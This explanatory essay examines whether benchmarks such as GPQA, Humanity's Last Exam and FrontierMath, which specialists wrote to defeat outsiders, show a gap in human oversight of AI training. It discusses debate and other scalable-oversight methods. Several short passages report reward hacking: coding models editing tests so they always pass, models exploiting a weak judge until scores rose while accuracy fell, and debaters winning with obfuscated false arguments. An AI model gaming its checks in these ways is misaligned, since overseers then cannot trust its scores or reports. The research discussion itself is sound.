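# Expert-written benchmarks that non-experts fail, and whether they show a gap in human oversight

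## The benchmarks and the claim about human oversight

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Several of the best-known ones consist of questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for capable people outside their field. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, FrontierMath covers mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam covers a range of academic subjects. Models now score very highly on some of these tests. Some people draw a conclusion from those scores about whether humans can still supervise the models' training, which the tests do not measure directly.

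GPQA shows most clearly where that conclusion comes from. David Rein and colleagues at New York University released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in late 2023. A typical question describes a reaction that starts from methylcyclopentadiene and passes through a bright yellow intermediate, then asks how many distinct isomers make up the final product. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. Skilled people from other fields, with open web access and an average of more than half an hour per question, scored 34%, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). If they knew the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guessed at the rest, their score would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By this rough estimate, a score of 34% means they could solve about 12% of the questions, even with web searches.

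The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 96.0% for that model and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both scores are for the Diamond subset, the 198 questions that passed the strictest filtering, while the 34% is for the larger set that includes them.

### Who checks the test and who trains the model

Any such score depends on an answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. A validator is a person who attempts a question that someone else wrote, to find out how hard it is or whether the key is right. GPQA had expert validators, who were trained in the question's field, and non-expert validators, who were skilled in another field and scored 34%.

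Labellers judge or write answers, and their work goes into training a model, whereas validators' work goes into a test. One person could do both jobs, but the GPQA figures cover only validators.

A labeller's judgments are one kind of training signal, which is any information used in training to mark a model's output as good or bad. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, the attempts are scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For example, a labeller can read two attempts at a competition mathematics problem whose answer is 204 and mark the better one. Because people are slow, developers commonly train a second model to predict labellers' choices and use it to score the attempts. This method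 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Alternatively, a program can compare the model's final answer with the stored 204 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is called a verifiable reward. For software, the program runs tests, and for a formal proof, it runs a proof checker.

The judge can also be another AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a judge model eight times whether a solution was right and used the share of favourable votes as the score, so six favourable votes earned 0.75.

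All three have drawbacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or exploitable. Verifiable rewards can also be exploited. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of coding models that edit the tests to always pass instead of solving the problem.

An oversight gap exists when the people supervising a model cannot reliably tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Training makes this gap more serious because it pushes the model towards whatever scores well, so the model learns to produce the errors that the scoring systematically rewards. Kenton and colleagues observed this with a weak judge model in place of the supervisor. As training went on, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They could detect the fall only because they had kept the true answers aside.

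*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the general problem mathematically. Let *f* be the function that takes a question to its right answer. A supervisor who can compute *f* can mark the model's work, but one who cannot needs another way to design training that teaches *f*, and then a way to check that the finished model computes *f* and not a function that resembles it.

### Why GPQA's authors wanted non-experts to fail

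An oversight gap is hard to study by experiment because, if no human knows the answer, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes choosing tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail. Non-specialists then supervise with help from a model, and the result is checked against the specialists' answers only at the end. If the non-specialists reach the same answers as the specialists, there is some reason to hope that the same kind of help would work on questions where no specialist knows the answer.

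In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, GPQA co-author Sam Bowman explained why existing material was not good enough for this. The New York University group had been using reading-comprehension questions about long stories. Two debaters who had read the story argued over the answer, quoting passages as evidence to a judge who could not see it. But if a debate runs long enough, the debaters end up quoting the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore their arguments. The stories were also on the web, so the researchers had to cut the judges off from the internet, a restriction nobody would want when supervising a real system.

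The GPQA researchers wanted a setting in which, according to Bowman's slides, "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters," so the questions had to be hard to answer with Google. The design therefore requires non-experts to fail. A physicist who cannot do the chemistry question stands in for a human supervising a system that knows more than they do, and the experts' answer key lets the researchers check afterwards who was right. GPT-4 with web search scored 39% at the time, and Bowman expected full demonstrations with AI debaters to wait for better models. Citing today's scores as a sign that this supervision problem has arrived is a different use of GPQA, though not necessarily a bad one.

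Assisted oversight methods, which most of the literature calls scalable oversight, help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. In the version Bowman described, a judge who ends up 75% confident in answer A gives A's debater a small positive reward and B's debater a small negative one, which trains both to win. Debaters must back their claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code that runs. If neither makes a satisfactory case, the judge can leave the question open.

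Debate is meant to give each debater a reason to expose the other's errors, and to leave the judge with one disputed point, which should take less knowledge to settle than finding the answer. In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, a single system argues for one answer and the judge has to find the flaws in its argument without an opponent's help.

The hope has theoretical support from the 2018 paper in which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate. If the judge can carry out only quick checks and the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate lets the judge certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most complexity theorists believe this class is far larger than the one a judge could certify by reading a single short proof.

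The result assumes that debaters play perfectly, which real debaters do not. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes one way this can fail, called an obfuscated argument. This is a false argument whose flaw neither debater has the computing power to find. Under the original rules, a dishonest debater can win with one.

Other methods divide the work differently. For example, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, which builds the training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions.

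### The inference in five premises

The step from benchmark scores to a claim about training is longer than it looks. Written out, it has five premises.

1. Validator accuracy measures what capable outsiders can do. The 34% marks a limit on what skilled people can achieve outside their own field, given time and a search engine.
2. A higher model score means that the model is right more often than those people are.
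3. People who cannot answer a question cannot judge an answer to it.
4. The people or programs that supply training signals are no better than the validators.
5. The benchmark questions resemble the tasks on which developers train models.

It follows that models already train on tasks where unaided supervisors cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, and that training now needs assisted oversight, such as debate.

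In the chemistry question, premises 1 and 2 mean that the physicist cannot count the isomers and the model usually can. If the model writes out a page of reaction steps, premise 3 means that the physicist cannot tell it from an equally fluent page that ends on the wrong number. Premise 4 is the assumption that a labeller or scoring program would do no better, and premise 5 is that such pages come up in training. The scores have no bearing on oversight without premise 3. If only premise 4 or 5 fails, they may still bear on oversight elsewhere, for example when a customer asks a finished model for advice, but they no longer show a problem with training.

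The worry about human oversight does not depend on GPQA. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that AI progress lets models take on harder and harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. At some point models will take on tasks too hard for humans to evaluate reliably, and Leike expected RLHF to start failing around that point. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that methods relying on direct human assessment "become untenable when AI outputs exceed human cognitive thresholds."

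Both are conditional claims about a crossing point. The benchmark scores appear to add a date for it, since models passed the non-experts on GPQA some time ago. Deriving that date from the scores requires all five premises.

### The opposing view

An opposing view is that current training contains few tasks beyond human judgement. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, took roughly this position in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025. Shah said the original worry was that superhuman models would make arguments people struggle to follow, or reason in ways so alien that people would have to rely on other AI systems to check them. He said this is "basically not true of current AI systems."

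Shah's remark is a year old and predates GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so it is not conclusive evidence about current models. *Human-AI Complementarity*, which Shah co-wrote with Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, warns that people find it increasingly hard to verify AI outputs and give good feedback on them. The warning is consistent with the remark, because judging outputs can get harder while people remain able to do most of it.

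Another argument for the opposing view doesn't depend on anyone's impression of current models. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a problem has a known answer, developers can use that answer instead of having someone judge the model's reasoning. Assisted oversight matters for the other problems, such as summarising very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. These tasks are very different from a four-option chemistry question. A defender of the opposing view can accept that a labeller would fail GPQA and still maintain that the same labeller, with enough time, can tell a good summary from a bad one.

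Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds expert understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and an engineer who could understand every change still could not read them all. If they are right, supervisors lack time and attention, and the kind of gap in specialist knowledge that GPQA measures is the wrong thing to look at. Their proposed remedy is quite unlike debate. Independent auditors would select pieces of work, and the responsible staff would have to explain them without AI help. Development of any piece they could not explain would stop until they could.

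Bodkin and colleagues also found no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol such as debate in production. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) likewise describes the field as largely theoretical so far, but warns that this may not last much longer. Labs may have held back because training does not yet depend on these methods, which would favour the opposing view, or because the methods are not ready. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) supports the second explanation, since it rates the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little validation at scale, and considers it premature to rank the available methods for agents in production.

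## How GPQA measured experts and non-experts

In Premise 1, the 34% that outsiders scored on GPQA counts as a limit on what capable people can do outside their own field. Whether that is right depends on who the outsiders were, how long they tried and how the researchers chose the questions.

### Six people for every question

David Rein and colleagues hired specialists in biology, physics and chemistry who held a PhD or were working towards one. Each question went through five steps.

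1. A specialist wrote the question and its four options, aiming for something that others in the field could answer and outsiders could not look up.
2. A first expert validator answered it, then saw the writer's answer and commented on the question.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. A second expert validator answered the revised version and commented in turn.
5. Three non-expert validators each tried to answer it. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants.

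Each question was revised only once, before the second expert commented on it, so those comments could not improve it. The first expert to answer one quantum computing question liked it and admitted to a careless mistake. The second pointed out that the wording gave quantum states a mathematical form that belongs to quantum channels, the operations that change those states, but the wording stayed the same.

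The non-experts typically had graduate training in another science, rather than being ordinary members of the public. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, explained on its podcast that the specialists tried one another's questions, which let the researchers see that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists.

Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A rough budget for one question is 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each of the two expert validators and 20 for each of the three non-experts, which adds up to two hours, or about $200. The whole dataset cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. At $200 each, $120,000 would pay for about 600 questions. The main benchmark has 448 because the researchers filtered the questions they had collected.

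The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average, which is more than twice as long as the expert validators spent if they took about the 15 minutes budgeted. The non-experts could also earn large bonuses for correct answers, and Rein thought many of them were interested in the problems themselves. A lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain their 34% accuracy.

The budget put tighter limits on the experts, since giving them much more time per question could have pushed the total cost to seven figures. Recruitment was also hard, because people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. GPQA's "experts" are qualified people in the right field, but they are far from being the leading authorities on each question.

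### What the 65%, the 74% and the 34% count

On the full, unfiltered set of questions, expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In the other 35% of cases, either the question was faulty or ambiguous or the expert got it wrong.

To separate them, the researchers read all the expert validators' comments. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert said the mistake was their own or described how they made it. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, and adding that to 65% gives the 74% that is often reported as a second expert score.

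The 74% is the rate at which experts agreed with the question writer after seeing the writer's answer and having the chance to retract their own, not a test score. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* wrongly describes it as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions they had identified as flawed. The researchers actually discounted the experts' own errors. Rein uses the 74% to estimate how many of the questions have a sound answer, and it suits that purpose. The 65% is the right figure to compare with a model's score, because a model gets no chance to retract.

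GPQA's expert accuracy may still understate what experts can achieve. Each question had two expert validators, so a single miss is hard to interpret. *ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, had eight chemists answer the same 600 questions. They averaged 73.3%, close to the accuracy of GPQA's experts, yet at least five of the eight picked the answer in the key on 94% of the questions. On 414 questions, two or three of the eight missed the key, and on 321 of those they chose different wrong options. If one of the wrong options had also been valid, they should have converged on it. One chemist scored 94.1% on questions from his own specialty.

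Chemistry is a broad field, and even two experts in the same subfield can know quite different things. A GPQA validator who missed a question may have specialized in a neighboring area. The 65% figure is the accuracy of one qualified person working fairly quickly, and a panel or a better-matched specialist would probably do better.

The raw scores also understate the gap between experts and outsiders, because both groups' scores include lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing lowers the outsiders' 34% to about 12% of questions known, and the experts' 65% to about 53%. By this estimate, the experts knew more than four times as many answers as the outsiders, though their raw score was less than twice as high.

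The formula assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, which is rarely true of a scientist with half an hour and a search engine. Someone who could rule out one wrong option on every question, and then guessed among the other three, would score about 33% without ever knowing an answer. The 34% is as consistent with this as with knowing 12% of the answers. The formula can also err in the other direction, because people can reason their way to a well-made wrong option and so do worse than guessing. The 12% is a rough indication that non-experts seldom solved these questions.

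Non-experts made three attempts at each of at least 448 questions, and those 1,300-plus answers are enough to estimate their 34% accuracy to within a few percentage points. Rein said in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, a 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, that statistical error in evaluations is usually "a tiny fraction of the actual uncertainty." For GPQA, the larger uncertainty is whether other non-experts, working under other conditions, would do about as badly.

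### Why human scores on the Diamond subset mislead

Both the 65% and the 34% come from the wider set, not from the Diamond subset, though Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a directory of benchmarks, lists both for Diamond. Developers mostly report model scores on Diamond. The original validators also have scores on the Diamond questions, but the way the researchers picked those questions distorts the scores.

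A question entered the subset if most of its non-expert validators got it wrong and either both experts got it right, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives a stricter rule, that both experts had to be right. That cannot be correct, because the experts would then have scored 100% on the subset, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives their score as 81.2%. If at least one of the two experts was right on every question, an average of 81.2% means that both were right on about 62% of the questions and only one on the other 38%.

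The 81.2% is a poor measure of expert ability because the researchers used the same expert answers to choose which questions to keep and to score the experts on those questions. Under this selection rule, the score could not have been below 50%, however little the experts knew.

For non-experts, the selection lowers the score instead. A question entered the subset only if at least two of the three non-experts got it wrong, so their score on the subset cannot be higher than one third.

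A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose three validators each have an independent 1/3 chance of answering any question correctly, and the researchers keep a question only if at least two validators fail. The expected results for every 27 questions are as follows.

| Validators who answer correctly | Questions out of 27 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Yes |
| One | 12 | Yes |
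| Two | 6 | No |
| Three | 1 | No |

The validators gave 60 answers to the 20 kept questions, and 12 were correct. Their accuracy on these questions is 20%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Their ability hasn't changed, but most of their lucky answers were on the seven discarded questions, where they were right 15 times out of 21. Three new people with the same ability would average 33% on the 20 kept questions.

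Real questions vary in difficulty, so some of the drop in a real dataset occurs because the remaining questions are harder. The guessing formula estimates that outsiders know the answers to 12% of the questions. Suppose all three know the same 12% and guess blindly at the other 88%. The filter removes every question they know, along with the guessed questions that two or three of them got right. Their score drops from 34% to about 17%, while new outsiders would score 25% on the remaining questions. About half of the drop therefore comes from harder questions, and half from using the same answers both to filter the questions and to calculate the score.

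### OpenAI's test of PhD holders

A fair human score on the Diamond subset has to come from people whose answers weren't used to choose the questions. OpenAI ran such a test in 2024 for the release of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company recruited experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions, and o1 became the first model to beat them, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). A question still counted if one of these experts made a careless slip, whereas two such slips under GPQA's own procedure would have kept it out of the subset.

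The experts in OpenAI's test almost certainly scored 69.7%, the figure, often rounded to 70%, that now circulates as GPQA's human baseline. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* documentation instead credits the 69.7% to "the paper", meaning GPQA's. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) cites an expert baseline of 70% as if it dated from the benchmark's release, and *FrontierScience*, the accompanying paper by Wang, Lin and colleagues, credits it to Rein and colleagues. But GPQA's own validators produced 65%, 74% and 81.2%, none of which rounds to 70%. The figure fits OpenAI's test much better, since o1 beat the experts there with a score of 77.3%.

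| Score | Who answered | Which questions | Share known, after correcting for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | GPQA's non-expert validators | Wider set | 12% |
| 65% | GPQA's expert validators | Wider set | 53% |
| 81.2% | GPQA's expert validators | Diamond | 75% |
| 69.7% | PhD holders, most likely OpenAI's recruits | Diamond | 60% |

The date when models overtook experts depends on which expert baseline is used. By OpenAI's test, o1 overtook them in September 2024. Stanford HAI, using the 81.2% baseline, dates it to OpenAI's o3 a few months later. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) gave only a range for expert accuracy, 60–80%.

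The selection's effect on the experts' score can also be roughly estimated. The original validators scored 65% on the wider set and 81.2% on Diamond, a rise of about 16 points. OpenAI's recruits, who were new to the questions, scored about 70% on Diamond, 5 points above the validators' score on the wider set. If the two groups were equally able, those 5 points reflect questions that are clearer or easier for experts, and the other 11 or so come from scoring the validators on questions that their own answers had helped to select.

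That "if" matters because OpenAI described its test in very little detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, requires developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline and what their qualifications were, including the specific fields of any experts. OpenAI's announcement mentions PhDs and little else. It does not explain whether a biochemist answered only biochemistry questions, how long people had, or whether they could search the web. If OpenAI recruited only a handful of people, they could also have been unusually strong or weak, and averaging over 198 questions would not correct for that. The test removes the selection problem, but the 70% is still quite uncertain.

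### How much of premise 1 survives

The non-experts' 34% is more reliable than any of the expert scores on Diamond. It comes from the wider set, so the Diamond filter did not distort it, and the non-experts were well trained and had good reason to try. A new group of non-experts would probably score a little lower on Diamond, since the filter removed many of the questions that non-experts can answer without guessing.

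The figure shows that people with graduate training in another science, working for a little over half an hour with the web but without AI help, seldom solved questions that specialists had written to stump them. It doesn't establish a limit, because the result could change if any of those conditions changed.

The most obvious limit is time. A physicist who spent a month with an organic chemistry textbook would surely do better on the chemistry questions, but GPQA did not test people after that kind of preparation. Half an hour per item is long for someone labelling thousands of outputs, but short for someone checking a single important result.

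GPQA's writers tried to come up with questions that outsiders could not answer by looking things up, so the non-experts' 34% accuracy doesn't measure how well a physicist would do on ordinary chemistry questions, many of which a good search would answer.

The ban on AI assistants did little to lower non-experts' scores in 2023, when GPT-4 with web search scored only 39%. It would matter much more today, because a non-expert who copied a current model's answers would score about as well as the model, and that score wouldn't measure whether they could have caught its mistakes.

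## How FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and similar tests establish difficulty

GPQA paid non-experts to try its questions, and they did badly. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath did not test non-experts. HLE consists of questions that AI models got wrong, and FrontierMath consists of problems that mathematicians rated as hard. Both methods can produce a very difficult test, but premise 1 requires a non-expert score like GPQA's 34%, and neither method provides one.

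### Questions that models got wrong

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected HLE's questions from nearly 1,000 specialists at more than 500 institutions. The two organizations offered contributors co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest ask for a short exact answer.

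Before submitting a question to Humanity's Last Exam, a writer had to test it on several of the strongest models of 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. The writer could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, because it might have guessed.

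According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), writers made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Some attempts were probably new versions of earlier questions, because the organisers encouraged writers to alter a question, for example by changing the number of options, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Human review cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000. The organisers published 2,500 and kept a separate set private to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public one.

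The organisers also used models to find questions that were too easy to look up. If a model answered a question correctly only with web search, they checked the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find by searching. GPQA used people with a search engine to find such questions.

Testing questions on models costs much less than testing them on non-experts. In GPQA, three non-experts cost about $100 per question. At that rate, testing the 13,000 Humanity's Last Exam questions that the models failed would have cost about $1.3 million. Testing only the final 2,500 would have cost $250,000, or half the exam's prize pool.

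### What the human reviewers did

HLE's reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields, but they did not have to solve a question if they lacked the background or would have needed more than five minutes. They checked whether the answer made sense as a response to the question. Their instructions, reproduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), estimated three to five minutes per review. GPQA's experts, by contrast, had to commit to an answer before seeing the writer's answer.

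Phan and colleagues knew that a question could stump models without testing advanced knowledge, and they used two rounds of review to catch such questions. In the first round, questions were usually supposed to be at graduate level or above, but reviewers could accept an easier one if the models had failed it, and a handful of riddles and film trivia questions were also acceptable. The second round was stricter, as easy questions that models got wrong scored 3 out of 6 on its rubric, and a question fit to include scored at least 5. Reviewers in both rounds gave an informed opinion about how hard a question was, but nobody checked that opinion by giving the question to people from other fields.

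The closest thing to a human test of Humanity's Last Exam was an audit before its release, in which students from leading US universities fully solved samples of 200 questions to find mistakes. Question writers could reply to the students' objections. The published result, a disagreement rate of 15.4%, is not a test score, because a student who got a question wrong and then accepted the writer's explanation would not have counted as disagreeing.

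Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) says human experts score around 90% on HLE in their own fields, but cites no source. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in language models, gives them an average above 90%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the HLE creators' account, reports no human accuracy. The 90% figure also fits poorly with the creators' audit. If experts still reject 15.4% of the answer key after hearing the question writers' side, experts who answered as they believed would score at most about 85%.

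"Humanity's Last Exam" describes a gap between the models and the "expert human frontier". That frontier makes sense as a pooled human score, the share of questions that at least one person in a group answers correctly. Every HLE question has a writer who knows the intended answer, so the contributors' pooled score is close to 100% by construction. No single contributor would come close to that, because the questions cover such different specialties. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

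### Hard for models and hard for people

Outsiders would surely fail both of those questions, and probably most of HLE. The share they would fail is much harder to estimate, because what makes a question hard for a model can make little difference to a person. According to HLE's reviewer instructions, models often get a question right once someone improves its mathematical formatting or turns an image into text. A mathematician would find the question about equally hard either way. Live Science also quotes a question asking for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology, which may well be difficult but does not obviously require a degree in classics.

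Difficulty for models also changes quickly. At launch, the four main models used as filters scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on HLE, partly because the organisers had removed the questions those models could answer. By February 2026, about a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, though the questions had become no easier for people.

How hard a person finds a question depends heavily on whether it is in their field, as the gap between GPQA's experts and outsiders shows. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, looked for a similar effect in 29 models. If one model were strong in chemistry and another in the humanities, HLE's eight subject labels would explain much of the pattern of right and wrong answers. The labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns, and the models differed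 mostly in a single general ability. Models therefore do not seem to have fields as people do, though they may still have narrower specialities, since eight labels are coarse and the multiple-choice questions are only a quarter of HLE.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) took the opposite approach and measured difficulty for people first. Four people attempted each of 315 short tasks with pen and paper and were right 80.3% of the time, typically within a minute or two. The final benchmark excludes every task that fewer than three of the four people solved, and accuracy on its 136 tasks is 90.8%. That figure has the same flaw as the experts' score on GPQA's Diamond subset, because this rule guarantees at least 75%. The 80.3% is a fairer estimate of how people do on tasks of this kind.

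Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) later tested outsiders on HLE. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, they gave biology-related questions from HLE and other benchmarks to ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science. On the HLE questions, participants scored 27.8% with help from AI models and less with only the web. The researchers ended this part early because a few participants found the questions posted in full online. Anyone who repeats the test on the public questions will have the same problem.

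### How mathematicians rated FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, with new, unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Every answer is a definite object, such as a large integer or a symbolic expression, that a program can check exactly (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Reviewers also looked for shortcuts, to keep the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics at or below 1%. Lucky guesses therefore matter far less than on GPQA. With a 1% chance of guessing right, a score of 19% means that people solved about 18% of the problems without guessing.

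Other mathematicians checked each problem for errors and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty rating. The ratings sort the problems into tiers. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 is graduate level, and Tier 3 is early research level. Tier 4, an expansion set, contains exceptionally hard research problems. The original benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, after a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

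The ratings are expert judgements, and Epoch AI has not always described them the same way. In 2025 it labelled Tier 3 "research level", but its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* uses that term only for Tier 4 and places the top of Tiers 1–3 within reach of an advanced graduate student. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the hardest problems can take experts weeks, but the June 2026 version gives multiple days. These times look like estimates, not measurements.

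Epoch AI also showed some of the research-level problems to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Timothy Gowers said the ones he saw were outside his area and looked like "things I had no idea how to solve." His reply is the best evidence from the launch that even a brilliant outsider would struggle, but it was a first impression, not the result of several hours' work. Terence Tao was slightly more hopeful about outsiders. He thought that if no real expert in the area was available, a graduate student in a related field might solve such problems with the help of AI and algebra software.

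A related benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, does include only problems that people have seriously tried and failed to solve, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. But those people were mathematicians, so the benchmark cannot show a gap between specialists and outsiders.

### The competition at MIT

Epoch AI first measured human performance on FrontierMath in a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 30 March 2025. About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. To enter, they had to show evidence of exceptional mathematical ability, such as a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the web and write code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Everyone received $150, with prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three places.

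Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, since models' mathematical knowledge was already far broader than any one person's, so it chose problems that suited the participants. Seven were general problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt. The other sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, the fields of the experts who had signed up. Advanced problems were worth two points and general problems were worth one. Teams gained another point for each of the five categories in which they solved at least one problem, which gave them a reason not to spend the whole afternoon on the general problems.

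The results below count problems solved, not points. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, which then led on FrontierMath.

| | Problems solved out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Typical range for a team | 3 to 6 | 13–26% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |
| All eight teams pooled | 8 | 35% |

The model beat the average team by less than one problem, far too small a margin to show which was better. Each of the five problems the model solved was also solved by at least one team. Fifteen problems were not solved by the model or any team.

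Epoch AI considered neither the 19% nor the 35% a good human baseline. The 19% is probably too low, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields, so teams were working partly outside their expertise. The 35% is too high for a comparison with the model, because it counts a problem as solved if any of eight teams solved it, whereas the model had one try. Epoch AI guessed that the fair figure for these 23 problems was between 20% and 30%.

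All of these figures also depend on the time limit. A team that divided the problems among its members had 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time for each, whereas Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thought it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time. The competition measured what strong mathematicians can do under time pressure, and the limit affected the model much less because it took only 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

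### From 19% to a baseline of 30–50%

The 23 problems were harder than FrontierMath as a whole. Tier 3 accounted for 70% of them but only 40% of the full benchmark at the time. To estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, Epoch AI calculated the share solved in each tier and weighted the tiers by their size in the full set:

*estimated score = 0.2 × (share of Tier 1 solved) + 0.4 × (share of Tier 2 solved) + 0.4 × (share of Tier 3 solved)*

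This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30% and the pooled score from 35% to 52%. The often-quoted human baseline of 30–50% comes from the 30% and 52% figures, but no team scored in that range.

The adjustment gives a few problems much more weight than the others. Going by Epoch AI's percentages, the competition had four Tier 1 problems, three Tier 2 problems and sixteen Tier 3 problems. The three Tier 2 problems share 40% of the final score, so each is worth about 13 percentage points, while each Tier 3 problem is worth 2.5. If any team had solved one more Tier 2 problem that no other team solved, the pooled estimate would have risen from 52% to about 65%.

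When Epoch AI applied the same weights to o4-mini-medium, it estimated that the model would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but the model had already scored 19% on it. The Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition were probably easier than most problems in those tiers. If the method overstated the human scores by the same factor, the baseline would fall from 30–52% to about 15–27%. That correction is also uncertain, because it assumes that the competition problems were easier for people to the same degree as for the model.

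So the 30–50% range is weak evidence. The 19% was actually measured, but the mathematicians were working fast, and some were outside their speciality. A biologist would presumably have done far worse, and an experiment to prove that seems unnecessary. But the competition cannot show the pattern that made GPQA useful for studying oversight, in which experts mostly succeed and outsiders mostly fail, because the experts here mostly failed too.

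### Specialists on questions from their own specialities

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to GPQA's method. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the biosecurity organisation collected questions from virologists and removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Non-expert failure was also a condition for inclusion in GPQA's Diamond subset.

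SecureBio also matched people to questions more closely than GPQA did. Each virologist named their areas of expertise and answered questions chosen to fit. The virologists averaged 22.1%, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* confirms that they had internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them.

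Much of the difference between the virologists' score of 22.1% and the 65% scored by GPQA's experts comes from the format. In the version the virologists took, each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone who flips a coin for each of *n* statements has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right, which is about 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten, compared with 25% for guessing on a GPQA question.

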